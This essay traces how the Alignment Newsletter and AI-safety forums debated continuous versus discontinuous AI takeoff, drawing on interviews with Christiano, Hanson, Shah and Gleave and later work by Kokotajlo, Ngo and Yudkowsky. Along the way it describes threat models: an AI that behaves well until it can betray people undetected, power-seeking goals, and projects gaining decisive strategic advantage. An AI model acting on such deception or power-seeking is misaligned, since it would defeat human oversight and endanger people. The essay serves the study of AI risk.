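The policy protected MIRI's researchers from attacks in front of hundreds of subscribers, but it also gave them less to respond to. If Shah left out an essay or summarised it without enthusiasm, its author could not tell whether he had a serious objection, and could not answer an objection that appeared only in the private edition. One reader remarked that the lack of strong negative opinions, though sensible for a newsletter, made correcting anything feel less urgent.

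In 2021 Shah warned subscribers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. He chose pieces partly for how well they fitted his understanding and partly for how much other researchers would gain from knowing about them, and neither criterion measured the work's value to the world. He said he was often wrong about a paper's importance even by his own standards. The warning came after three years of issues, so anyone who had already drawn conclusions from what he highlighted would have had to reconsider them.

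### The risk of an information cascade

Shah's main worry about the newsletter was that it could cause an information cascade. He wrote in 2019 that nearly everyone in the field read it. They might all come to believe something because it had appeared there, and then become far too confident by treating each other's agreement as independent evidence.

An invented example shows the size of the possible error. A researcher begins with even odds on whether takeoff will be continuous, and five colleagues each say that it will. Suppose a colleague who has thought about the question independently is twice as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. Five independent opinions would then multiply the odds by two five times:

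- Five independent opinions give odds of 32 to 1, or about 97%.
- Five colleagues repeating one newsletter count as a single opinion, which gives 2 to 1, or about 67%.
- Four colleagues repeating the newsletter and one who worked it out alone count as two opinions, which gives 4 to 1, or 80%.

If the researcher doesn't know where the opinions came from, 97% will seem reasonable in all three cases. But that figure is overconfident in the second and third, even if takeoff turns out to be continuous.

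Shah thought this was unlikely. He argued that readers would forget most of the newsletter's ideas because it contained so many, and that only a large idea he repeated often could spread this way. The clearest example was his opposition to the Bostrom/Yudkowsky paradigm, yet that paradigm still seemed common among researchers. He would also have been very surprised if existing researchers had adopted a large idea solely because others believed it, though he allowed that they might give others' beliefs too much weight.

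The first part of this argument is persuasive for minor claims. It is weaker for takeoff, which bears on many alignment proposals, so an editor often had reason to mention it. The survival of the old paradigm in April 2019 is also weak evidence that the newsletter was having no effect, because the newsletter was only a year old and a view can remain common while it is losing supporters. To show that there was no effect, Shah would have needed to know how many researchers held the view before and after the newsletter began.

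His last point concerned only existing researchers. But he listed helping newcomers to learn without a mentor as one of the newsletter's main benefits, and newcomers know less, so they are less able to resist a confident editor. They seem to have been a large part of the audience. In a mid-2022 survey of alignment resources, people rated those they had used for more than half an hour on a scale from 0 to 4. Paid technical alignment researchers gave the newsletter an average of 3.2, one of the highest scores, but the published totals imply that only about six of them rated it, compared with at least 28 or so people trying to enter the field. Shah had advertised the survey in issue #172, which may have led more subscribers to respond.

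A cascade requires only that researchers, even established ones, give too much weight to other people's beliefs. In the example, the researcher counts their colleagues' evidence several times, but nobody adopts a view solely because colleagues hold it.

One reader gave Shah further reasons not to worry. The newsletter clearly separated his opinions from those of the papers' authors, which should discourage uncritical agreement. If nothing in the newsletter ever became widely accepted, that would be a bad sign too, since a healthy field ought to settle some questions. The reader also expected AI safety researchers to be unusually alert to cascades.

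Shah replied that he was happy for his correct opinions to spread, but was asking about the times when he was wrong. He pointed out that people know journalists write newspaper articles, yet many still agree with the articles uncritically. Most of those readers aren't experts, but he was concerned that researchers reading outside their specialities might not be critical enough either. He accepted that the field's alertness helped and was the main reason he wasn't too worried, though he wasn't confident it was enough.

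Shah had the stronger argument in this exchange. A label such as "Rohin's opinion" helps the person reading the newsletter, but it is lost when that person repeats the opinion to a colleague. The colleague can't tell that it came from the same email as the last four opinions they heard, and being alert to cascades doesn't help much without that information. Researchers would have had to ask each other where their beliefs came from.

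It also bothered Shah that readers rarely responded. Apart from one colleague at CHAI, someone commented on the content only about once every three or four weeks. Most issues on LessWrong have two comments or fewer, though #80, about researchers who were optimistic about AI risk, has 95. Shah wondered whether readers were quiet because what he said was reasonable or because they already believed it. He decided the most likely explanation was that he told people things they hadn't known but agreed with as soon as they read them. If so, a mistaken opinion of his could have spread with little resistance. But email subscribers had no obvious place to comment, so the lack of replies may not show that they agreed.

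The reader who thought cascades unlikely also suggested, as a remedy, that two or more contributors write different opinions of the same paper. Subscribers would then see that informed people disagreed and that readers needed to judge the paper for themselves. The team that Shah recruited later in 2019 could have done this. By 2021 most of its members had stopped contributing, and Shah was content to leave it that way because, he said, the newsletter had shifted towards being about his views.

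## The newsletter issue on AI safety by default, 2020

Issue #80 of the newsletter was a special edition about researchers, including its editor, Shah, who thought AI would probably turn out safe "by default". Shah's *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* (January 2020) summarised four interviews that AI Impacts had held the year before with Christiano, Hanson, Shah himself and Adam Gleave, another doctoral student at CHAI. Longtermists give great weight to the distant future, and many people working on AI risk were longtermists.

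Shah found that the four agreed on three points. They were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk and thought discontinuities relatively unlikely. They were more hopeful about solving the problem later, when researchers would know more about it. They also expected ordinary machine-learning researchers to try to fix it as evidence came in. Both of these last two views depend on the early warnings that a gradual takeoff would give.

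### Christiano, Hanson and Gleave

Christiano estimated that AI risk lowers the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could halve that loss. He started from the view that few things can do this much harm, since a hundred separate 10% losses would leave only about 1/38,000 of the value. He also thought it obvious that developers will try to build AI that does what they want.

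He weighed this against two arguments for doom. The first is that an AI that intends to betray people will behave well until it can succeed, so testers can't tell it from a safe one. The second is that nobody has a precise definition of "doing the right thing" that developers could select for. But Christiano gave a decent probability to each of three possibilities, any of which would be enough to avoid doom: the problem doesn't exist, it needs only a little effort to solve, or people agree not to build such systems.

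In Shah's summary of his argument, Christiano hardly mentions takeoff. Takeoff matters mainly for the early warnings that Christiano said would change his mind, such as an AI attempting a betrayal that was not catastrophic.

Hanson still held the position he had defended against Yudkowsky in 2008. Progress in most fields comes in small steps, so he expected the same of AI and thought human-level systems were probably centuries away. He thought intelligence was a large collection of mostly narrow tools that people would have to find one by one. AI would advance suddenly only if intelligence were instead a single simple thing to discover. He also cited research suggesting that humans are unique because they learn from each other's culture, which offers another answer to Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees.

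Hanson wanted perhaps a hundred people to monitor AI risk, and thought most work done before anyone had a concrete design would be wasted. He also worried that the field's thousands of "fans" would confidently predict doom whatever the researchers said, teaching the public to ignore later warnings.

Shah agreed with almost all of this, although he noted that it was more or less an argument against his own job. He mainly objected to Hanson's claim that a smarter agent working for someone else can do that person only limited harm. He did not mention their larger disagreement, which was about timing. Both expected gradual progress, but Shah thought there was about a 50% chance of AGI within twenty years, while Hanson expected human-level AI centuries later.

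Gleave doubted that anyone would build an AI that could fight all of humanity while starting with no resources or legal protection. A discontinuity could produce one, but he saw little reason to expect a discontinuity because AI seemed to be advancing through more computation rather than fundamental insights. He gave about a 10% chance that safety is as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view suggests, in which any design not based on mathematical principles is unsafe.

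In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, Gleave was less certain about takeoff. He leaned towards a slow one, but found it plausible that world output would double within six months without first having doubled over 24 months. He gave only a 20–30% chance that safety would almost certainly be solved by default, and put the chance that safety work could make a difference at 60–70%.

### Shah's 90% and 70%

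Shah put about 90% on AI not causing an existential catastrophe without additional intervention by longtermists. He gave four arguments:

- People will see problems in advance and fix them, because nobody wants to build unaligned AI.
- Future systems probably won't divide neatly into a goal and a general intelligence that pursues it, as many classic arguments assume.
- More capable systems will be easier to interpret, because they will use concepts that humans use, at least until they are far beyond human level.
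- Rival developers have little reason to race recklessly, since a slightly larger share of power isn't worth a higher risk of extinction.

He then wrote that all of these except the one about goals are "quite weak" if takeoff is discontinuous. The exception offers little reassurance, because he had told his interviewers that it mostly made him less confident in the existing arguments for risk and did not give him an argument for safety. He put the chance of doom at 70% if takeoff is discontinuous, though he said he was very confused about what such a world would look like.

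These two figures limit how likely Shah could have thought a discontinuous takeoff was. If p is its probability, and r is the risk in a gradual takeoff, then:

0.10 = 0.70p + r(1 − p)

Since the risk from a gradual takeoff can't be less than zero, Shah's chance of a fast takeoff can be at most 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or about 14%. If a gradual takeoff carries a 5% risk, that chance falls to about 8%. Christiano had given a fast takeoff about one chance in three, although his definition of "fast" could include some smooth growth. Combining his one-third with Shah's 70% risk from a fast takeoff gives a total risk of at least 23%, more than twice Shah's published 10%. Much of the optimism in Shah's figure therefore came from his confidence that takeoff would be gradual.

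The calculation assumes that both figures rest on the same condition, but they may not. In the transcript, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah gave the 90% for a world in which the AI safety field had vanished but its past work and conscientious AI researchers remained. He gave the 70%, "maybe more", for an AI that went from below human level to 10,000 times human level in a week, and did not say that the safety field had vanished. If he was assuming that safety work continued, the risk without it would be above 70%, and the limit on p would be below 14%.

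Shah's example was also extreme. A smaller jump might be much less dangerous. If it carried a 20% risk, it could have a probability of up to 50% without raising the overall risk above 10%. The 14% limit therefore applies to the enormous jump Shah described, and he could consistently have thought a smaller one more likely.

Shah didn't want people to take the 90% too seriously. In the comments under Bergal's *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (2019), the post with which Asya Bergal of AI Impacts introduced the interview, he said that on another day he might have answered 80% or 95%. He later wrote that his pessimism about discontinuous takeoff should perhaps add five percentage points to the risk. The limit on p changes accordingly:

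| Overall risk without longtermists | Highest possible chance of a discontinuous takeoff |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7% |
| 10% (the published figure) | 14% |
| 15% (with the later addition) | 21% |
| 20% | 29% |

### The choice of interviewees and the treatment of MIRI

AI Impacts had looked for optimists, and Bergal told Shah at the start of the interview that the interviewers were particularly interested in sceptical or "safe by default" arguments. The four men's agreement therefore isn't evidence of what share of researchers expected gradual progress. Their opinions were also not fully independent, since Shah and Gleave worked at the same centre.

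Shah chose to give the optimists a special edition, though he had not picked the interviewees and the series had no matching interviews with pessimists for him to summarise. He also copied the edition to the Effective Altruism Forum because he thought it would particularly interest readers there.

He told readers in the opening paragraph that the interviewees, himself included, were optimists. As usual, he labelled his own opinions, and he disagreed with each of the other three on some points. For example, he rejected Christiano's view that early failures to solve alignment are weak evidence about its difficulty, because he thought the problem was too vague to compare with the clean mathematical problems Christiano had in mind.

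MIRI's researchers appeared in the issue mainly as people the interviewees disagreed with. Readers learned that MIRI thought prosaic alignment was probably impossible and expected trial and error to produce only solutions that appear to work, but they learned little about its reasons. Shah called takeoff his biggest disagreement with more pessimistic researchers but gave none of MIRI's arguments for a discontinuity.

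Shah may not have known MIRI's reasons well enough to do so. He told AI Impacts that MIRI apparently still believed in fast takeoff, that he had no clear picture of why, and that he expected its reasons would move him towards fast takeoff. That expectation already gave him grounds to move part of the way. He added that he disagreed with MIRI about so much that hearing its reasons might not change his mind. He left all this out of the newsletter, so subscribers did not learn from it that he had not heard MIRI's full case.

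Shah also dropped two qualifications from his own estimate. AI Impacts had recorded the 90% as his view before he took other researchers' opinions into account, and as covering only human extinction caused by AI systems working against people. In the newsletter it became the chance that AI "would not cause x-risk", a term that covers every kind of existential catastrophe. This made him seem more optimistic than he had been in the interview. But he also applied the 70% to discontinuous takeoff in general, when he had given it for a leap within a week, and that made jumps seem more dangerous. Since the changes went in both directions, they look more like the effects of shortening a long interview than like bias.

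Shah stayed closer to what Gleave had said than AI Impacts had. AI Impacts wrote in its summary that Gleave thought discontinuous progress "extremely unlikely". In December 2019, a reader called ofer objected under a copy of the interview, *Conversation on AI risk with Adam Gleave*, that Gleave had sounded less certain and had said only that he didn't see much reason to expect such progress.

In *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (2020), Bergal wrote that all five of AI Impacts' interviewees, who also included the computer scientist Ernest Davis, seemed to expect a takeoff without discontinuities. Their optimism often came from this expectation and a belief that people would fix problems as they found them. Bergal's impression was that MIRI's researchers disagreed on both points. Many of the optimists, including Shah, said they did not understand MIRI's views well.

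Bergal was also struck by how few of the reasons were technical. Economists or sociologists are perhaps better placed to judge whether companies will stop and repair a faulty AI system or patch it and carry on. Bergal's instinct had been to defer to safety researchers about AGI, and subscribers with the same instinct may have trusted the four men on questions outside their expertise.

### Objections from readers

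Many replies to the newsletter were about takeoff. One commenter accepted that if there was no "foom", people could probably correct their mistakes until AI was safe, but expected early AGI to give its owner a decisive advantage. Shah agreed that most of his arguments don't work if there is a foom.

Another commenter described how ordinary machine learning might produce a jump: a company spends $1 billion on an automated search for better neural-network designs, and the search finds AGI although no earlier system had come close. Shah asked why a $100 million search would not already have found something nearly as good. If good designs are not especially rare, extra searching soon brings little benefit. For example, the best of n random draws between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1), so going from 100 draws to 1,000 raises the average only from 0.990 to 0.999.

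The commenter replied that AGI designs might be as rare as one in ten billion, in which case ten times as many searches would give about ten times the chance of finding one. Shah answered that designs for almost-AGI would be less rare, perhaps one in a billion, and so would probably be found first. This is Christiano's argument that somebody usually makes the slightly worse version first. But the commenter had pointed out that a single search could pass through almost-AGI on its way to AGI, so that progress which was gradual within the search would seem sudden to everyone else.

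A third reader accepted continuous progress but denied that it would leave enough time. In this reader's scenario, developers settle on one alignment method and then discover a deep flaw that they can only patch. Failures might compound over a couple of years until they became catastrophic, and the research needed for a different method would never have been done. Shah said such cases were why his estimate was 90% and not 95% or 99%.

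Shah had more trouble defending his claim that developers would fix problems properly. A commenter pointed to an Uber self-driving car that had killed a pedestrian, and said its developers had programmed it not to take evasive action after detecting an imminent collision. The commenter described this as a crude workaround for the car's inability to tell safe situations from unsafe ones. Shah conceded that this was evidence against his position. He also said he had become less optimistic in the previous week about races between developers, after talking to AI governance researchers.

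Some readers objected that Shah had presented Christiano's opening argument, which was about value, as if it were about probability. One wrote that if you are falling from a 90-storey building, most of the value lies in the worlds where a net happens to catch you, but you will almost certainly hit the ground. Shah added a link to a comment that explained the argument.

The issue's portrayal of MIRI led one reader, who called the issue "very illuminating", to ask whether MIRI believed that AI would cause human extinction without a formal proof of its safety. DF, a commenter on Bergal's post, instead understood that MIRI, or at least one of its researchers, wanted a strong argument that could survive strict scrutiny, and that only some parts of it had to be proofs. Shah found this plausible and said he felt much the same, so he was closer to MIRI on proofs than subscribers would have guessed.

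*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* lists the issue first in its further reading, ahead of Christiano's own essay. A reader of Bergal's post, who had heard Yudkowsky's arguments for years, reported in a long comment being less worried about AI than before. The main reason was the idea that an AI made of learned habits would be unlikely to plan very far ahead, but Shah replied that he did not believe this.

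## How posts about continuous takeoff were restated, 2019 to 2021

Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* on his own blog about six weeks before the newsletter's first public issue and more than four months before the Forum's beta version. Both channels could pass his argument on, but some readers found it without them. The AISafety.com Reading Group discussed it when it came out, and LessWrong users argued about it in their own thread.

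The Alignment Forum and the Alignment Newsletter took up the argument later, in parts. Forum authors quoted the passages they wanted to discuss, and in 2020 Shah restated the doubling test in issue #97 of the Newsletter. He gave the test correctly but called it a definition of "continuous takeoff", noting in brackets that Christiano's word had been "slow".

### A request for rebuttals

On 21 April 2019 the LessWrong user SoerenMind asked why nobody had answered the arguments for gradual takeoff from Christiano and AI Impacts. In 14 months SoerenMind had seen no convincing rebuttal, and none by an established researcher that was longer than a comment. As more time passed without one, SoerenMind gave less weight to the possibility that people who expected a jump were right.

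Others in the thread had reacted similarly. One researcher basically accepted the arguments for continuous takeoff, hesitated only because many people still disagreed, and was surprised that no response had appeared. Most of this researcher's work now assumed a continuous takeoff. Another commenter found the two pieces unconvincing and planned to write a rebuttal, but had still moved away from fast takeoff after reading them. Three people are a small sample, but they attributed their changes of mind to the original essays and the lack of a response, and none mentioned the newsletter.

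Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked readers not to mistake his colleagues' silence for agreement. In 2018 he had posted brief reactions from Soares and Yudkowsky as *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, and Habryka copied them into the thread. Yudkowsky argued that even if evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability, hominids had still become good at science quickly, so he did not see how the point about selection answered the chimpanzee comparison.

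Soares objected to the word "discontinuity", which in his experience people usually attached to misreadings of his position. He thought the main disagreement was about where early progress in AGI would come from, with Christiano's side expecting existing systems to move along their improvement curves while he expected new systems to start on much steeper curves, as Google's search engine did between not working and working a little. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that she usually used the word to mean one system doing much better than the one before it, and by that definition Soares did expect a discontinuity.

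Lukas Gloor, who said he wasn't a firm believer in a jump, suggested that knowing how to learn might be a threshold. He imagined copies of himself at 12 and at 19, each given a thousand years to read the internet. The 12-year-olds would probably produce nothing useful, while the 19-year-olds might produce a great deal. He didn't think it was obvious that the change between those ages would be gradual. He also pointed out that a smooth curve could be so steep that a project two months ahead would have a decisive lead.

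Shah also replied in the thread to Donald Hobson, who argued that there must be a level of ability below which an AI can't build anything smarter than itself and above which it can. Hobson said that if research talent limited progress and computing power was plentiful, the first AI past that level could improve itself many times in a day. Shah answered that this would follow only if algorithms suddenly became much better, and that Hobson had given no reason to expect that.

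### From "slow" to "continuous"

A user called Raemon complained in the same thread that "slow takeoff" meant an even faster takeoff without a sharp break, and later proposed "smooth" or "continuous" instead. The reading group had thought that Christiano's definition conflated how long takeoff lasts, how smooth progress is around human level, and whether one project gets far ahead of the others.

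In late 2019, Matthew Barnett tried to clear up misconceptions about continuous takeoff in a LessWrong post. He defined it as a takeoff in which no single project gets far ahead of everything before it. He preferred "continuous" to "slow" because he thought the length of takeoff mattered less than whether a project could break the trend. One example of continuous progress is a family of image-generating programs that went from poor black-and-white faces in 2014 to nearly photographic ones by late 2018, with each paper a little better than the last.

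A reader asked about AlphaGo, the DeepMind Go program that had beaten top human players and whose success had seemed sudden. Barnett thought it probably was a discontinuity, caused by DeepMind spending far more on Go than anyone else, and he expected smaller gaps in spending on commercially useful AI. Another reader quoted the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who doubted that AlphaGo had clearly departed from the trend. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated from the progress of Go programs to predict superhuman play in four years, which was one year off.

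Barnett followed this with a list of the definitions of takeoff in use. In his summary for the newsletter, Shah sorted them by what they measured, and warned readers that the result was more an analysis than a summary:

| What the definition measures | Gradual takeoff | Sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of ability among projects | Many projects share the work | One project far outpaces the world |
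| Time from human level to strong superintelligence | Decades to centuries | Minutes to days |
| Growth of world output | Doubling time shrinks fairly smoothly | The growth curve breaks |

Christiano's scenario is gradual by the last measure but too fast to count as gradual by the second, since he expected the main changes to take years. The summary was fair to both camps and showed how two people could agree about the future but disagree about whether to call it slow.

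The new vocabulary made a middle position easier to hold. Barnett recalled that during the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, anyone who doubted "foom" seemed to be on Hanson's side. By 2019 many people rejected both views, and "continuous" allowed them to say that takeoff could be smooth, fast and dangerous. Incremental improvements could even give a country a huge advantage. European armies, for example, conquered much of the world with rifles that had improved gradually.

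The change in terms also allowed people to change sides without changing their forecasts. Someone who expected AI to go from modest to overwhelming in two years, with no break in trend, might have called this "fast" in 2017 and "continuous" in 2020. Some of the apparent movement towards gradual takeoff may therefore be relabelling. The replies to SoerenMind show that some people did change their minds, but a count of researchers who said they expected continuity would include both them and those who had only changed the label.

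The change made it harder to argue for a jump. People who expected one had previously needed to show that takeoff would be very quick, and now they also had to show a break in a trend. Gloor's steep, smooth curve supported their practical worries but counted in favor of the other side. One of Barnett's readers preferred the word "gradual", because a discontinuity in mathematics can be tiny and people feared a rapid change in the growth rate. In a later discussion, another commenter imagined a program gaining total power within a millisecond and asked what evidence could show whether it had done so continuously. The answer depends on the timescale, since any change looks smooth at a fine enough scale and all of human technology looks like a jump on an evolutionary one.

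These complaints continued after the terms changed. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* argued that "fast" and "slow" takeoff were unclear and brought in other assumptions, such as that a slow takeoff would make alignment much easier. By contrast, Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) treated intuitions about continuity as one of the main sources of disagreement in AI safety.

### Shah's summary of Martin's essay

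Sammy Martin wrote *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* in 2020, partly in reply to the philosopher Will MacAskill. MacAskill had said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the old arguments for AI risk were about one AI undergoing an intelligence explosion, and that the new ones shared little with them except the conclusion. Martin agreed that this would be worrying if true, because it would suggest that researchers were still confused about basic questions after a decade of work.

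He argued that the old and new scenarios both assume an AI that matched people at everything could do AI research, so progress from that point would be very fast. Progress in 2020 was much slower, and the dispute is about what happens between then and the arrival of such an AI.

A jump requires self-improvement to go from impossible to possible at some threshold. In the continuous version, as Christiano had argued, weaker systems already speed up research. Martin added a curve for this version to a diagram from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The curves are about equally steep after human level, but the continuous one begins to climb earlier, so it reaches human level sooner if AI research is equally difficult in both cases.

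Martin also thought researchers were right to have become less confident in a jump. He compared AI with guns, powered flight and nuclear weapons. Guns improved through many separate inventions, so their overall progress was roughly continuous. Powered flight arrived suddenly, mostly because few people were working on it. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly because a chain reaction needs several breakthroughs at once. Martin thought AI was too valuable to be neglected as flight had been, so a jump would require intelligence to resemble a chain reaction. He found the arguments about that hard to judge, and he did not think believers in a jump faced a colossal burden of proof.

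Shah posted his planned newsletter summary under the essay. He wrote that Martin thought the takeoff debate was about a smaller issue than it might seem, because both camps expected extremely rapid progress after human level and disagreed mainly about how much progress would come before it. On this view, the arguments for AI risk had not really shifted. Shah said he would not summarise the individual arguments. He agreed that the debate was about the path to powerful AI, but called this "a pretty important question". To show its many ramifications, he linked to a map of key hypotheses in alignment that he had made with Ben Cottier in 2019.

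This described Martin's main claim accurately and didn't caricature either side. But it left out his judgement that people were right to lose confidence in a jump. Shah shared that judgement, and an editor trying to promote continuous takeoff would have kept it.

The summary also left out that Martin had set out to explain the practical differences between the two kinds of takeoff, including whether weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. This was unfair to him. Subscribers who read only the summary would have thought that Martin considered the dispute minor and that Shah was correcting him, when both believed it mattered for research.

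The phrase "both camps" also left out people who belonged to neither, such as Hanson, who did not expect a human-level AI to cause explosive growth by improving itself. Shah took the division into two camps from Martin, who had written as if nearly everyone accepted the explosion and disagreed only about what would come before it.

In the comments, a reader said that how long AI took to advance mattered more than whether it advanced continuously. Shah disagreed. He thought that whether AI advances in jumps determines which research agendas can work, and that the amount of time makes very little difference to this. He was less sure about AI policy, but guessed that continuity would matter a lot there too.

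### Ten jumps of a century or more

The first item in issue #97 was Grace's update on AI Impacts' study of 37 historical trends. The researchers measured jumps in years of earlier progress, as in the 2018 survey, and found ten of at least a hundred years. A newsletter contributor, Nicholas, summarised the study and sorted the cases by their apparent causes:

| Apparent cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| A big, seemingly misguided effort at something nobody else was trying to do | Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the Paris Gun |
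| The Atlantic Ocean, which made a threshold | First intercontinental ballistic missile, first nonstop transatlantic flight |
| A breakthrough, then more investment and faster progress | Two telegraph cables, nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors |
| Unclear | George Washington Bridge |

Nicholas thought AGI might resemble the cases that began with a breakthrough. Shah agreed that these were the most relevant, but added that each involved a radically new technology, as when telegraph cables replaced ships. He thought such a change unlikely for AI if progress came mainly from more computing power, though it could happen if deep learning stalled and researchers needed different algorithms. Subscribers saw two opinions with different emphases. One reader had proposed this the year before to protect against information cascades.

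The study also found no jump in chess ratings, or in results at the ImageNet image-recognition contest when AlexNet entered. Nicholas was surprised about AlexNet, the neural network widely credited with starting the deep-learning boom in computer vision. He wondered whether two earlier years of results were too few to set a trend, whether the measure missed what people meant by a breakthrough, or whether researchers had attributed gradual progress to a single event.

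The study convinced him that jumps happen, but his main reservation was that it lacked a clear denominator, so he couldn't tell how often they happen. Ten cases from 37 trends give a rate for technology in general only if those trends are typical of it.

Neither opinion compared these results with the 2018 survey, in which AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. Two years later it knew of ten jumps of at least 100 years. Looking harder will always turn up more cases, so the true rate may still be very low. But the survey's case for doubting a jump in AI depended heavily on that rate, so the comparison would have strengthened the case for expecting one.

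Issue #97 did include other evidence for a sudden takeoff. AI Impacts had searched for sudden doublings of world output and found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. These are better precedents than the medieval case that Kokotajlo had examined and rejected. Shah reported both, and noted that a doubling over 6,000 years had come before the one over 1,000, so there was some warning of the faster growth.

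Nicholas also summarised an AI Impacts post by Rick Korzekwa on whether the study should describe past progress or test how well people could have predicted it. An engineer who knew the bottlenecks might have foreseen a leap that looks sudden on a graph. Shah thought prediction was the more useful question for AI, but he accepted the study's focus on description because it is hard to reconstruct what someone knew at the time.

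The issue was fairer than #80 had been to people who expected a jump, mostly because it gave readers evidence they could use themselves, though that evidence came from other technologies. It still did not include the reasons MIRI's researchers had for expecting a jump in AI, and nobody had published a full statement of those reasons for Shah to summarise.

### Kokotajlo on leads in a continuous takeoff

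Some Forum posts also argued against the reassuring conclusions that people drew from continuous takeoff. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, assumed that Christiano was right and that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world. AI Impacts, which doubted the arguments for a discontinuous takeoff, republished the post on its site.

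Kokotajlo began with military history. He thought that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead would often have been enough to defeat everyone else, and imagined the Germany of 1939 arriving in the world of 1910. If progress ran 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it ran 100 times faster, about four months should be. He thought a leading AI company could use everyone's public discoveries while keeping its own discoveries secret, and that investors might support it for years without a profit. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the Americans.

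Christiano replied that a company that refused to sell its technology would earn less than its rivals and fall behind. Wei Dai suggested that the company could sell services without revealing how they worked, as Google does with search. Another commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo's figure of 30 years applied to large countries. A project's spending of $1 billion a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, and would have to double about 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés had also started with a tiny fraction of Mexico's resources.

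By January 2021 Kokotajlo had found a more serious problem, which he said none of the commenters had noticed. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" is decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If rivals discover 100 ideas a year, a project that is 300 ideas ahead has a three-year lead. If discovery speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year and the project now has 400 secret ideas, its lead shrinks to less than five months. To stay three years ahead it would need 3,000 secret ideas, as many as a 30-year lead required at the old pace.

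A project that made most of the world's discoveries could keep up, but in a continuous takeoff many projects contribute, so the leader's time advantage tends to shrink. Kokotajlo wrote that his original argument was wrong and advised LessWrong not to include the post in its review of the best posts of 2019. Some users wanted it included anyway, because its main claim might still be true and it had started a useful discussion.

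He kept part of his conclusion. He thought a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage, and that it might take control of a government through lobbying rather than war. Christiano had agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, so neither thought that continuous progress ruled out a single winner.

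### Ngo on chimpanzees and missed ideas

Ngo, who had written summaries for the newsletter, criticised Christiano's argument more directly in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, posted on the Forum in 2020. He was disappointed that such an influential argument had received so little engagement. The Forum had also hosted a question titled *Responses to Christiano on takeoff speeds?*.

Ngo split Christiano's answer to the chimpanzee comparison into two claims. The first was that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture if evolution had been selecting for it. The second was that people building AI will keep pursuing every simple change that makes it much more useful. Ngo gave the first a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%.

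Ngo's doubts about the first claim came partly from work by Lewis and Laland on how skills spread. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, a chain of learners lasts about 1/(1 − p) steps on average. Raising p from 90% to 95% doubles the length from 10 steps to 20. A slightly cleverer animal might therefore benefit far more from culture. In that case, the sudden rise of humans would come from how intelligence works, and AI might go through something similar. Ngo thought this kind of explanation was about as likely as Christiano's, at 40% to 45%. He gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills were too complex for other species to acquire.

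On the second claim, Ngo pointed out that AI researchers had dismissed neural networks for years. They also design modern systems only in outline and leave the details to training, which makes an important missing ability harder to notice or specify. As computing power grows, a discovery that would bring a small gain in one decade might bring a huge one in the next, if new ideas are worth more when there is more hardware to run them on.

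A commenter multiplied Ngo's two probabilities and found that Christiano's answer has only a 15% chance of being right, if it needs both claims and they are independent. The commenter asked why Ngo had updated only slightly towards a very fast takeoff, and offered a possible reason. The chimpanzee comparison may fail for other reasons, so defeating Christiano's objection would not prove that a jump is coming.

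MIRI's researchers agreed with part of Christiano's account. In the discussion of Barnett's post, a commenter who wrote for MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky had also argued that evolution selected only weakly for general intelligence, but had used this to explain why they expected a fast takeoff. If selection was that weak, an AI no smarter than a crow but designed for science might outdo people at it.

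Ngo thought researchers would learn more by calling both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's scenarios "fast takeoff" and comparing them with Hanson's, in which AI only raises the economy's exponential growth rate. Under those labels, a researcher who switched from Yudkowsky's view to Christiano's would still expect a fast takeoff.

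## Yudkowsky corrects a summary of his argument, 2021

Ngo took his disagreements to Yudkowsky in September 2021, in conversations on the chat service Discord that Soares moderated. MIRI planned to publish the transcripts, and Shah wanted to cover the first one, about how hard alignment is, in the newsletter. On 6 November he emailed Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft summary and asked them to check that he wasn't misrepresenting them. He remarked that a conversation is much harder to summarise accurately than a paper.

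Authors usually asked Shah for only small changes, but Yudkowsky objected to several of the draft's central claims. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) includes the draft, the replies and the long argument that followed. Shah's final version is in the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022), so readers can compare each objection with the published summary.

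### The draft's four steps

Shah's draft gave Yudkowsky's argument in four steps:

1. People will keep improving AI until they reach AGI. Then either the world ends, or somebody uses the AI for a "pivotal act" before a careless developer destroys the world.
2. Either outcome requires plans that change the world. The simplest way to make such plans is "consequentialist" reasoning, which means forecasting what actions will lead to, looking for obstacles and finding ways round them. Long lists of shallow heuristics, like those in current deep learning systems, probably won't be enough.
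3. Developers select AI systems for doing impressive things, so they will eventually get systems that reason this way. But the selection doesn't constrain what goals the plans serve, and most goals give an AI reasons to survive and seek power. Unless people find a way to constrain the goals, they should expect an existential catastrophe.
4. None of the methods suggested so far seems to prevent this.

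A pivotal act is something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. In his dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky gave the example of using tiny self-copying machines to melt all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He said he didn't plan to do this and used it only to show how much power such an act would need.

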